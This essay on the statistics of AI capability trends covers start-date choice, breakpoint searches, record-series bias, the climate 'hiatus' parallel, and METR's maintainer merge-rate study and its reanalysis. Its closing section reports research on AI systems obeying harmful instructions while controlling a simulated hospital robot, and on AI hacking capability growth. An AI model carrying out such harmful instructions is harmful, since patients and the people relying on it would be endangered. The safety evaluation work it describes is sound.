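METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on its enlarged task suite, so the series that starts in 2019 uses their old time horizons. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes would grow to 19 hours in a year at the rate since 2019, and to 93 hours at the rate since 2024.

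A later start also makes the slope less certain. If $n$ systems come out at even intervals over $T$ years, and their results scatter around the line with standard deviation $s$, the standard error of the slope is about

$$\frac{s}{T}\sqrt{\frac{12}{n}}$$

Halving the period also halves the number of systems, so the standard error becomes 2.8 times as large. METR reports an interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, but none for the doubling time since 2024.

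Whether a steeper recent line is good evidence of a speed-up depends on why the analyst chose the start date. METR had a practical reason to start in 2023, the first year for which it had results from both suites. But according to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, an online commentary, METR had already noted in its original March 2025 report, based on six data points, that progress might have sped up in 2024 to one doubling every three to five months. For those six systems, using a steeper line from 2024 as evidence of a speed-up is circular, because METR noticed the steep stretch before measuring its slope.

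Systems released after the 2024 date was chosen provide a test of it. Three of them set records in METR's January table: o3 (121 minutes), GPT-5 (214 minutes) and Claude Opus 4.5 (320 minutes). A line fitted to these three alone has a doubling time of 158 days, which is shorter than the long-run figure but longer than the one since 2024. Three points spanning seven months are not enough to determine which of the two trends fits better.

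Ho and colleagues fitted a line to capability scores up to September 2024 and showed that it slightly underestimated the following year's scores. They say they chose that cutoff with hindsight, because reasoning systems were about to appear, and describe it as in some sense the most pessimistic choice.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shortened its estimated doubling time for AI hacking skills within a few months. Its trends report gave eight months as an estimated upper bound. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* dates that estimate to November 2025 and adds a February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months, measured from the arrival of reasoning systems in late 2024. The change raises the implied annual growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends.

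AISI's reason for the later start, a change in how developers train systems, did not come from its own cyber results. But by February 2026 METR and Epoch AI had both reported faster progress since 2024, so AISI chose the date when evidence of a speed-up was already available. When AISI left out one system at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The trend therefore does not depend on one unusual system, but the check does not test the choice of start date, which was the same in every version.

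It is unclear how far the two newest systems, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceed the trend. Only six of AISI's tasks take people eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Mythos Preview passed all six on every attempt and GPT-5.5 did the same on five. AISI does not claim to know whether these results are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

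A separate study by the firm Lyptus Research shows the same pattern. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports doubling times of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be, because Lyptus and AISI both use METR's method and all three organisations test many of the same systems.

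### Searching for a breakpoint

An analyst can estimate the date of a breakpoint from the data instead of choosing it in advance. The usual method is to fit a two-part line for every candidate date and keep the date with the smallest sum of squared residuals. The analyst still has to test whether the change in slope differs from zero by more than chance would explain.

An ordinary significance test can assess whether a trend changed at a particular date if the analyst chose that date before seeing the results. If the analyst found the date by searching the results, the same test gives too many false alarms, because random scatter nearly always makes a straight trend look bent somewhere, and the search picks the place where it looks most bent. For a series of 17 systems, like the one Epoch AI uses below, a rough calculation suggests that a search followed by an ordinary 5% test would report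 a break in about one in five series whose underlying trend is straight.

In 1993 the economist Donald Andrews published the standard remedy for searching the data for a break date. The analyst calculates the test statistic at every candidate date, then compares the largest with the distribution of the largest statistic in series without a break. This requires a much higher threshold. Hansen's lecture slides *Structural Breaks* (2012) give an example in which seven parameters may change at the break and the largest statistic is 27. After a search, the 1% threshold is 26.72 and the p-value is 0.008, compared with 18.5 and about 0.0003 for a date fixed in advance.

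Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, reported that the corrected thresholds in one row of the 1993 table, the row for eight parameters, were too low. With a common choice of candidate dates, they produced false alarms 8.4% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

These tables are only a rough guide for evaluation trends. Hansen notes that Andrews assumed the explanatory variables behave the same way throughout the series. Release dates violate this assumption because they keep increasing. The tables also assume long series. A safer approach is to simulate thousands of straight trends with the real release dates and a realistic amount of scatter, then search each one for its best break. The p-value is the share of simulated series whose best break is at least as strong as the best break in the real data.

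Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the method in 1998 to series with several breaks. The analyst tests one break against none, then two against one, with a suitable threshold at each step, and every segment must contain a minimum share of the data. AISI's cyber results would need two breaks if the doubling time really fell from eight months to 4.7 and then fell again. The last segment would contain only Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and a line fits any two points exactly, so AISI is right not to declare a new trend.

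### Epoch's break in April 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* applies a breakpoint search to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale. The data cover 149 systems from December 2021 to December 2025. Epoch AI kept only the 17 systems that set a record and tested 5,000 possible breakpoints, excluding the first and last tenth of the date range. The best-fitting breakpoint was 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, which Epoch AI describes as a 90% acceleration.

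Epoch AI compared the broken line with a straight one using AIC and BIC, two standard scores that reward a close fit and penalise each extra parameter. The broken line scored better on both. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, the broken line scored better in about 90% of the resamples on AIC and 80% on BIC.

Neither AIC and BIC nor resampling fully accounts for the search for a break date. AIC and BIC count the date as one ordinary parameter, but choosing it from thousands of candidates lets the line fit noise more closely than one ordinary parameter would. Resampling shows that the result holds when some systems are left out, but it can't show how often a straight trend would produce an apparent break, because every resample comes from data that already contain one.

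Epoch AI published the scores, so anyone can repeat the test and correct for the search over break dates. The slope changes by 7.1 points a year, or 3.2 standard errors. If the date had been fixed in advance, the 5% threshold would be 2.1 standard errors and the p-value about 0.007. Allowing for the search raises the threshold to about 3.1 standard errors and the p-value to about 0.04, so the break is still significant, but only just. This calculation assumes independent errors of equal size, which is doubtful for a series of records.

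The estimated speed-up depends heavily on the three oldest systems, Gopher, GLaM and Megatron-Turing NLG. They came out within eight weeks of each other and scored between 104 and 110, with intervals 27 to 33 points wide. Epoch AI advises caution with scores from before 2023. The next table shows the line refitted from three starting points, with Epoch AI's scores and break date unchanged.

| Start of series | Before April 2024 (points per year) | After April 2024 (points per year) | Ratio |
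|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, December 2021 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.9 |
| GPT-3.5, March 2022 | 4.5 | 16.0 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2.7 | 16.2 | 6.0 |

Starting three months later roughly doubles the ratio. The break also becomes much clearer, at almost eight standard errors, so the search for a breakpoint is no longer a reason to doubt it. Epoch AI writes that leaving out systems from before 2023 does not substantially change its conclusions, and the later pace is almost the same in every row. The earlier pace is much less certain. In the last row it is based on two systems, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and GPT-4's interval runs from 115 to 133. The evidence that progress sped up is therefore stronger than the evidence that its pace nearly doubled.

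The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than the acceleration itself. Epoch AI says it roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning systems, but the 90% interval for its date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, ending just before o1-preview came out in September.

Time horizons have a similar problem. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, fits a two-part line to METR's record-setting systems and puts the start of the faster trend around February or March 2024. Repeated fits, each leaving out a random fifth of the systems, gave a date before mid-May 2024 in 95% of cases and a date at or before the start of 2023 in 5%. Epoch AI, also using METR's results, put the break in October 2024 and estimated an acceleration of only 40%.

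This may be partly because these lines must be continuous. Suppose a score rises by one point a year, jumps by one point when a new technique arrives, and then rises by two points a year. The lines before and after the jump, if extended, meet one year before the technique arrived. A two-part line that cannot jump therefore tends to bend too early. Epoch AI's later comparison of eight shapes found both a jump and a steeper slope with reasoning systems. Commenters on the post raised another possibility, that developers were already using more reinforcement learning before o1-preview, for example in Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

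### How soon a speed-up can be detected

Ho and colleagues tested whether governments could use their index to detect, within months, that AI systems had begun to accelerate AI research. They simulated capabilities that rise steadily and then suddenly rise faster, and benchmarks that become harder at a constant pace. They scored each simulated system on a random quarter of the benchmarks. They then rebuilt the index from these scores, looked for a break in the trend among the leading systems, and counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the break was a set multiple of the slope before it.

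The method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months when noise was moderate and all systems accelerated. Noise affected the delay most. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. The size of the acceleration had surprisingly little effect on the delay.

The warning comes early partly because the method raises the alarm easily. In simulations without any acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that an acceleration has begun. Even if the method never missed one, an alarm would only raise that chance to 40%:

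$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.38} \approx 0.40$$

Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation, and say better statistical methods could reduce the false alarms.

On real data, the method found a break in April 2024, after which the slope was 1.95 times as steep. That is just below the threshold of 2 for counting as an acceleration, although Epoch AI reported nearly the same change as a speed-up. A rule based on the ratio of two slopes also ignores the uncertainty in those slopes. The refit that starts with GPT-4 has only two systems before the break, yet it would give by far the strongest alarm under such a rule.

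### Why records rise by themselves

Most of these analyses use a frontier series, which keeps only systems that set a record. This is sensible because the most capable system available usually matters most for safety. But the record can rise without any improvement in the underlying ability.

If every system had the same true ability and scores differed only through measurement error, the expected record would still rise as developers released more systems, and it would rise faster when releases became more frequent. The expected record equals the true value with one system, and is 0.56 standard deviations above it with two, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. On a safety test with a standard error of 3 points, going from two systems to ten would raise the expected record by about 3 points with no real progress.

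For time horizons, the bias is probably small. METR's intervals extend about a factor of two in each direction, which corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly half a doubling. With that much error, going from four systems to sixteen would add about 0.4 doublings to the record, while two years of growth at the rate METR has measured since 2023 adds 5.6 doublings. The actual bias is likely to be even smaller, because part of METR's error comes from its choice of tasks, and an easy suite raises the results of all systems together without favouring any one of them. The bias matters more when the trend is slow or each system gets only a few attempts at a test.

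A record score is also more likely than other scores to be partly due to good luck. A lucky record is harder for the next few systems to beat, so progress can appear to pause and then jump. Retesting each record-holder and plotting only the second result removes much of this luck.

Including every system avoids the selection but changes what the trend measures. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, which scores 125.8 on Epoch AI's index. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which scores 150.0, and the cheaper GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, which score 144.2 and 139.8. The score rose by 10.1 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but by 7.9 from GPT-4 to the average of the three new systems. The second rate is lower because it includes the cheaper models, so it reflects OpenAI's product range more than the limits of its technology.

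Turning the records into a daily series, as Epoch AI did in two of its four versions of the data, also changes the slope. For the 17 record-setters in Epoch AI's search, a single straight line gives these slopes:

| Data used | Points per year |
|---|---|
| Each record, on its release date | 10.9 |
| Best score so far, on every day | 9.9 |
| Straight lines between records, on every day | 9.4 |

The three series contain the same scores but weight them differently. Eleven of the 17 systems came out after the April 2024 break, in the last 41% of the period, so a line fitted to the records gives more weight to the later, faster years. The daily series weight every day equally.

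Treating daily values as separate measurements would also make the standard error look about one-ninth of its correct size, because these 17 results become more than 1,400 daily values. Epoch AI's stability check avoided this problem by dropping whole blocks of days.

A frontier series also includes only systems that someone has tested. METR lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 on its results page among recent systems without a time horizon, and explains that it has limited capacity and may skip releases. If one of them would have set a record, its gain is counted as part of the next tested system's. Until then, a chart that carries the best result forward stays flat, just as it would if there had been no progress.

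### The warming "hiatus"

Climate science had a long public dispute about the same choices. A strong El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific Ocean, made 1998 exceptionally hot. In the following years, many commentators argued that global warming had stopped or paused.

In its 2013 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) put warming from 1998 to 2012 at 0.05°C per decade, less than half the 0.12°C per decade since 1951. It also showed that the estimate depended on the start year, as fifteen-year trends beginning in 1995 and 1996 were 0.13°C and 0.14°C per decade. The uncertainty interval for the 1998 to 2012 trend ran from −0.05°C to 0.15°C per decade, so the data were compatible with either a pause or no slowdown.

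In 2015 Karl and colleagues corrected for differences between ocean temperatures measured by ships and by buoys, and found that warming since 2000 had been about as fast as in the second half of the twentieth century. Fyfe and colleagues replied in 2016 that the slowdown was real. They argued that a baseline from 1950 to 1999 was misleading because it included an earlier period with little warming, and that warming in the early 2000s was slower than in the decades just before. The start of the comparison period thus became as contentious as the choice of 1998.

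Rahmstorf, Foster and Cahill argued in 2017 that the slowdown in warming was not statistically significant once the analysis accounted for the freedom to choose its dates. They also objected to fitting separate trend lines that do not meet, because the jump between them can hide warming. By the same standard, they argued that three record-hot years in a row, from 2014 to 2016, were not in themselves evidence that warming had accelerated.

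The debate has since turned to whether warming has accelerated. In 2024 Beaulieu and colleagues searched four temperature records for breaks and found none after the 1970s in most of them, despite the extreme heat of 2023. They calculated that their method could detect only a rise of at least 55% in the warming rate, so it could have missed a smaller acceleration. Foster and Rahmstorf then reduced the scatter in the data by removing the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun's output. They found that temperatures had risen significantly faster since about 2015 than in any earlier ten-year period since 1945.

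## Short series: how a real rise can lose to a flat line

In March 2026 a dispute similar to the warming debate began about AI systems, but over only five data points rather than many decades of temperature records. METR had fitted a rising line to the rate at which software maintainers would accept AI-written code. A blogger replied that a flat line predicted the same rates better, and concluded that AI systems had not improved at programming for over a year.

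### Tests and maintainers

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An AI system writes a patch (a proposed change to the code), and automated tests determine whether it solves the problem. A pull request (PR) is a request to merge a patch into a project's main code. The maintainers who run these projects are stricter than the tests, because they also care about style and side effects on other code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares the two standards.

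METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing which system wrote each one. The patches addressed 95 problems and came from five systems: Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), GPT-5 (August 2025) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025).

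METR counted every patch that failed the tests as a rejection, so the maintainers mostly reviewed patches that had passed, between 30 and 63 per system. They also reviewed 31 failed patches for 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a good patch.

When METR gave maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each system's merge rate by 0.68, so that a system whose patches do as well as the human ones scores 100%. On this scale, merge rates were on average 24.2 points lower than test pass rates (standard error 2.7). They also rose more slowly, by 9.6 points a year (standard error 5.5). METR considers the first result strong and the second only suggestive.

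METR also reports the difference in slopes without dividing by 0.68, which is 15.5 points a year. The two versions together give the slope of the merge rate itself. If $g$ is the yearly rise in the test pass rate and $m$ the yearly rise in the raw merge rate, then

$$g - m = 15.5, \qquad g - \frac{m}{0.68} = 9.6$$

The solution is $m \approx 12.5$ and $g \approx 28$. The same calculation with the average gaps gives a mean merge rate of 23% and a mean test pass rate of 58%. METR's line for the raw merge rate therefore rises by about 12.5 points a year, which is more than half the mean merge rate.

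### The reanalysis

Entropic Thoughts' blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* appeared about a week later. Its author thought METR's chart showed a step up towards the end of 2024 and no improvement after that, and checked this impression with leave-one-out cross-validation. This method omits one system, fits a line to the other four and uses the line to predict the omitted system's result. It repeats this for each system and averages the squared errors.

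| Description of the merge rates | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | 0.0129 | 11.4 points |
| Step, then flat | 0.0117 | 10.8 points |
| Constant | 0.0100 | 10.0 points |

The constant did best and the rising line did worst. Entropic Thoughts concluded that merge rates had not increased in the later part of the series and that AI systems "have not improved in their programming abilities for over a year".

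### Five invented scores

A small example shows how a rising series can produce this ranking. Suppose five systems, released at equal intervals, score 20%, 32%, 30%, 24% and 34%. The least-squares line rises by 2 points per step, from 24 to 32. Its mean squared error is 19.2, compared with 27.2 for a flat line at the average of 28. The sloping line was bound to fit at least as well, because least squares could have chosen a slope of zero. Cross-validation is meant to remove this advantage, and here it reverses the ranking:

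| Omitted score | Line predicts | Constant predicts | Line's squared error | Constant's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 30 | 100 | 100 |
| 32 | 23.4 | 27 | 73.5 | 25 |
| 30 | 27.5 | 27.5 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 24 | 32.6 | 29 | 73.5 | 25 |
| 34 | 29 | 26.5 | 25 | 56.3 |
| **Average** | | | **55.6** | **42.5** |

The constant has the lower average error, but the data are far from showing that the true trend is flat. The 95% interval for the slope runs from −3.7 to +7.7 points per step, which is anything from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 31 over the whole series. The difference between the two average errors is 13.1, less than its rough standard error of 15.5.

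The line suffers most from the omission of the end points. Without the first score, the other four have a slope of exactly zero, so the line predicts 30 and misses by 10. When the first score is included, the line misses it by only 4. In general, omitting point $i$ increases the line's error there from the ordinary residual to

$$\frac{\text{residual}_i}{1-h_i}, \qquad h_i = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(t_i-\bar t)^2}{\sum_j (t_j-\bar t)^2}$$

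Statisticians call $h_i$ the point's leverage, because it measures how strongly the point pulls the line towards itself. The two end points each have a leverage of 0.6, so omitting either one multiplies its residual by 2.5. The factor is only 1.25 for the line's middle point and for every point under the constant. If omitting an end point multiplied the line's residual there by only 1.25, the line would score 36.9 and beat the constant.

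When an end point is left out, the line has to be extrapolated using a slope estimated from four noisy scores. The constant has no slope to estimate, so it can predict better even when the scores really are rising, as long as the rise is small compared with the noise.

The size of rise that the line needs can be calculated. Suppose scores truly rise by $b$ per step, with independent errors of standard deviation $\sigma$. For five evenly spaced systems, the expected leave-one-out errors are

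$$\text{line: } 1.82\,\sigma^2, \qquad \text{constant: } 1.25\,\sigma^2 + 3.125\,b^2$$

The line has the smaller expected error only if $b$ is greater than about $0.43\,\sigma$. In the example, the scatter around the fitted line is about 5.7 points, so the threshold is 2.4 points per step. If the real rise were 2 points per step, the constant would have the smaller error on average. Forward-looking cross-validation, which Epoch AI used on longer series, would leave even fewer scores for estimating the slope.

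### How large a rise five systems can reveal

A more direct approach is to ask how precisely METR's five systems can measure a slope. The least-squares slope is a weighted sum of the results:

$$\hat b = \frac{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)\,y_i}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2$$

If each result has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the variances of the terms add up:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat b) = \frac{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2\,\sigma^2}{S^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{S} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{standard error} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2}}$$

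To be significant at the 5% level, an estimated slope must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true slope is exactly that large, random error will push half the estimates below the threshold. For 80% power, the true slope must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 standard errors in total.

With release dates measured in years, $S$ for METR's five systems is almost exactly 1, so the standard error of the slope, in points per year, is about equal to $\sigma$. A merge rate of 23% on 95 problems has a sampling error of 4 to 5 points. If $\sigma$ is 4.5, the true rise would have to be about 13 points a year for the test to have 80% power. A true rise of 5 points a year, which would add 25 points in five years, would be significant only about one time in five.

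METR's figures imply a slope of 12.5 points a year, about 2.8 standard errors from zero. If sampling error were the only source of scatter, this would be good evidence that merge rates rose across these five systems (p ≈ 0.005). But systems also differ for reasons unrelated to their release dates. If those differences bring the total scatter to 7 points, the slope is only 1.8 standard errors from zero and no longer significant. METR's intervals leave out this extra scatter because they treat the choice of systems as fixed. However, all five systems attempted the same problems, which makes the slope somewhat more precise than this calculation implies.

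Most of the evidence for the rise comes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which appeared eight months before the next system and contributes 64% of $S$. Its leverage is 0.84, so leaving it out multiplies the line's residual there by more than six. With these release dates, the line beats the constant on average only if the true rise exceeds $1.9\,\sigma$ a year, which is 8.6 points when the scatter $\sigma$ is 4.5 points and 13 when it is 7. The constant could therefore easily beat the line even if merge rates were rising at the slope of METR's line.

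The claim that progress stopped in early 2025 has even less support, because it concerns only the last four systems, released within about seven months. The standard error of their slope is about 10 points a year, so 80% power requires a rise of 28 points a year. Merge rates, which averaged 23%, would have had to rise by 17 points in seven months. If they had kept rising by 12.5 points a year, an analyst would have found a significant increase only about a quarter of the time. An equivalence test could not rule out a large rise either, because the 95% interval for the slope is almost 40 points a year wide, whatever the estimate.

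METR's time horizons have the same problem over short periods. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out fifteen months later and was clearly more capable. The trend is visible over several years but hard to see between neighbouring systems.

### A step chosen from the chart

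The step function in the reanalysis has the same problem as a searched breakpoint, because Entropic Thoughts chose the step's position after looking at the chart. Leave-one-out cross-validation corrects for this only if, each time a system is left out, the analyst chooses the position again using only the remaining systems.

That is hardly possible with five systems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the only system from before the proposed step, so omitting it leaves no data on the earlier level, and the step function cannot predict its score without an extra rule. In the invented series, a step after the first score has a mean squared error of 39.9 if the average of the later scores, 30, is used to predict the first. If the analyst skips the first score, the error is 24.9. The constant's error of 42.5 includes the first score, so it is comparable only with the 39.9.

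Entropic Thoughts accepts that ability may have stepped up in late 2024, but its results do not support this either, because the constant model has a smaller error than the step model. Taking the smallest error as the sign of the true trend would mean that there was no step, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifteen months earlier. If five systems are too few to rule out the step, they are also too few to rule out a gradual rise.

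"Over a year" also covers more time than the data, which are noisy and span only seven months. The last system in the series came out in September 2025, more than five months before the post. In a postscript, Entropic Thoughts acknowledges that nobody had measured newer systems as carefully and that a clear improvement since then is possible.

In the Entropic Thoughts newsletter *LLMs are not getting better, SQL in Haskell, and maths!* (2026), the author admits to being a pessimist about data who calls a slight positive trend "no trend". This habit is a useful guard against enthusiasm, and several people had claimed large improvements during 2025 without comparable evidence. But in a series with so little statistical power, it will turn many real improvements into reports of no progress.

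Some of the criticism is correct. METR's series does not clearly show an improvement after early 2025, and a rising line fitted to five points should be tested on data left out of the fit. Merge decisions are also better evidence than automated tests of whether a project can use a patch as written. Overall, the series cannot distinguish a plateau from continued growth.

### Mixed product tiers

Commenters on the reanalysis objected that the five systems do not form a natural sequence. Three are from Anthropic's mid-priced Sonnet line, one is from its more expensive Opus line, and one, GPT-5, is from OpenAI. A low merge rate for GPT-5 may reflect OpenAI's training priorities or how well the system works with the test software, rather than a pause in progress across the industry. METR found that GPT-5 had substantially weaker code quality than the Anthropic systems.

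One unusual system near the end of a series can determine whether the line or the constant has the lower leave-one-out error. In the invented series, raising the fourth score from 24 to 30 changes the errors to 33.6 for the line and 36.5 for the constant, so the line now has the lower error. Excluding GPT-5 after seeing its result would also be a choice guided by the data. An analyst can avoid this by deciding in advance to compare each Sonnet system with its successor, or by allowing each developer its own level. With one OpenAI system, however, the second approach uses GPT-5 only to estimate OpenAI's level, so GPT-5 adds no information about the slope.

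Programming ability can improve even when the merge rate is truly flat, because a patch that fails to solve the problem and a patch with one clumsy function both count as rejections. METR found that merge rates barely improved from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, but many patches went from failing the tests to having only code quality problems, which are easier for a person to fix. From Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the improvement was mostly in code quality.

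The systems also had only one attempt, while a human contributor can revise a patch after feedback. METR expects better instructions could fix many of the remaining problems and does not present the merge rates as a limit on what the systems can do.

### Whether the gap is widening

METR's own claim about trends concerns whether test pass rates rise faster than merge rates, which would make the benchmark increasingly misleading. Entropic Thoughts disputes a different claim. METR published several versions of the comparison between the two rates. In the next table, a positive number means the test pass rate rose faster.

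| Version | Difference in slopes (points per year) | Standard error | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative to human patches (main version) | 9.6 | 5.5 | 1.7 |
| Raw rates | 15.5 | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| Raw rates, patch more than 80% of the way to a merge counts as a pass | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Record-setting systems only | 4.1 | 12.1 | 0.3 |
| Sphinx only | 21.4 | 7.6 | 2.8 |
| pytest only | 23.7 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
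| scikit-learn only | −12.1 | 10.0 | −1.2 |

The last four rows use rates relative to human patches. The raw rates alone would provide overwhelming evidence of a widening gap. In the main version, the difference is significant at the 10% level but not at the 5% level.

Dividing by 0.68 causes this change because it makes the merge rate's slope 1.47 times as steep and leaves the test pass rate unchanged. The correction is sensible if the maintainers are equally inconsistent about human and AI-written patches. But the 68% comes from only 47 reviews and has a standard error of nearly 7 points. A baseline of 61% would reduce the difference in slopes to about 7.5 points, and one of 75% would raise it to about 11. METR's standard errors do not include this uncertainty.

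Which rate improved faster also depends on the scale. Relative to its own average, the raw merge rate rose by about 55% a year, slightly faster than the test pass rate at about 49%. In log-odds, the test pass rate was ahead again, rising by about 1.1 a year compared with 0.7 for the merge rate.

The record-setting version omits GPT-5, which never led on the benchmark. The gap in slopes shrinks mainly because the merge rate rises faster without GPT-5. Including only record-setters biases a series upward, but test pass rates in this one rise about as fast as they do across all five systems. The standard error of 12.1 is surprisingly large. Dropping one system with GPT-5's release date should raise it only from 5.5 to about 6, if the sampling errors are similar. The difference of 4.1 would not be significant with either standard error.

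The results for the three projects differ more than chance would usually allow (p is about 0.01 for the hypothesis that all three have the same true difference). The gap widened on Sphinx and pytest, but the estimate for scikit-learn has the opposite sign. Sphinx and pytest each had a single reviewer, so the data cannot separate the effect of the project from that of the maintainer's personal standards. The data cover only three of the benchmark's twelve projects, so it is unclear which pattern is typical.

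Review order probably does not explain the pattern. Maintainers saw some problems several times, with patches from different systems, and could have become harsher or more lenient as they went. METR tested for this by comparing successive rounds and found that the acceptance rate changed by only 1.6 points per round, with a standard error of 3.7.

Converting the results to time horizons makes the trend even less certain:

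| System | Horizon by automated tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min |

Lines fitted to the logarithms of these rounded values give doubling times of about 4 months when the tests judge the work and 14 months when the maintainers do. METR reports a difference of 9.8 months, with an interval that runs from 2 months shorter for the maintainers to 158 months longer. The interval is so wide because the doubling time grows without limit as the maintainers' slope approaches zero.

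The gap in level is much clearer, at roughly sevenfold for Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, the study's co-author Joel Becker argues that even a twofold to tenfold gap can close quickly when capabilities double every three to six months. A sevenfold gap is 2.8 doublings, so at that pace the merge horizon would reach the current test horizon in 8 to 17 months. At the 14-month doubling time, it would take more than three years. The merge series is too short to show which pace applies.

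### Merge rates for newer systems

The five systems METR tested predate GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which many programmers consider a turning point. The Decoder notes that much of the later enthusiasm about AI coding concerned these two models. In January, the software developer Willison (2026) described them as an apparent inflection point, where small improvements had suddenly made many harder coding problems solvable. That description would fit either a flat merge rate until September 2025 or a steady rise before then. It is also one developer's impression, so it cannot replace another round of reviews.

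The closest later measurement is a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company worked with maintainers of 36 open-source projects to create 150 tasks and written criteria for a mergeable patch. A patch that violates any essential criterion scores zero, and other patches earn credit for each criterion they meet. Automated tests check some of the criteria, and an AI system judges others, such as readability.

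In June 2026 the best system, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on the hardest 50. These figures cannot extend METR's series because Lu and colleagues used different tasks, gave the systems each project's guidelines, and reported each system's score at its best level of reasoning effort. Adding Opus 4.8 to METR's chart could show either a large rise or a decline since Claude Sonnet 4.5, depending on which set of tasks the score came from.

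The benchmark may eventually produce its own series of results, but it has already changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a revision that gives a score of zero to runs flagged for looking up solutions online, and it lists version 2.0 separately. Estimating a trend across versions would require testing some systems on both.

Merge decisions in real projects provide far more data, but they measure something different, because people choose which tasks to give AI coding tools and can ask for changes before merging. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) covers 9,428 AI-written pull requests in 489 popular Python projects, up to November 2025. The projects merged about 77% of them, compared with the average of 23% implied by METR's figures.

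Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that merge rates stayed relatively stable over time. They measured time in "quarters" by dividing the period between each project's first and last AI-written pull request into four equal parts. A quarter can therefore last days or months, and one project's first quarter can coincide with another's last. The study also groups patches by product, such as Claude Code, although developers regularly replace the AI system inside a product. So merge rates could look stable even if newer systems were much better, especially if people gave them harder work.

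A change in the mix of products can also create a trend. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) covers 33,596 AI-written pull requests, 65% of them by OpenAI's Codex. The merge rate is 83% for Codex and 43% for GitHub Copilot. If Codex's share fell to 45% and every product kept the same merge rate, the overall rate would drop from 71% to 65%. The choice of projects can change the merge rate even for a single product. Copilot's is 69% in the sample of Python projects.

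Extending METR's review to newer systems would make a trend much easier to detect. If the same maintainers assessed one more system's patches for the same 95 problems, and that system was released a year after Claude Sonnet 4.5, the standard error of the slope would fall from about 4.5 to 2.7 points a year. The review would then have 80% power to detect a rise of 7.5 points a year. With only the original five systems, detecting a rise of 5 points a year would take about 550 problems per system, more than SWE-bench Verified contains.

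## Trends in harmful behaviour: all systems pooled or each compared with its successor

Whether AI systems appear to be getting safer depends partly on which systems an analyst compares. In a 2026 study that pooled 72 systems, the newer ones were clearly less likely to follow harmful instructions. In a study that compared nine systems with their successors, five of the successors did better and four did worse. On part of a third benchmark, release date explained almost none of the differences between systems.

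### Seventy-two systems in charge of a hospital robot

Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, tested whether AI systems controlling a simulated hospital robot would carry out harmful instructions. They used AI systems to write 270 instructions, 30 in each of nine categories, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or giving one patient another's medication. Each tested system received a description of the room and a list of 11 robot skills, and could plan a series of actions or refuse. GPT-5.4 judged every response against the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics. The violation rate is the share of responses that broke at least one principle.

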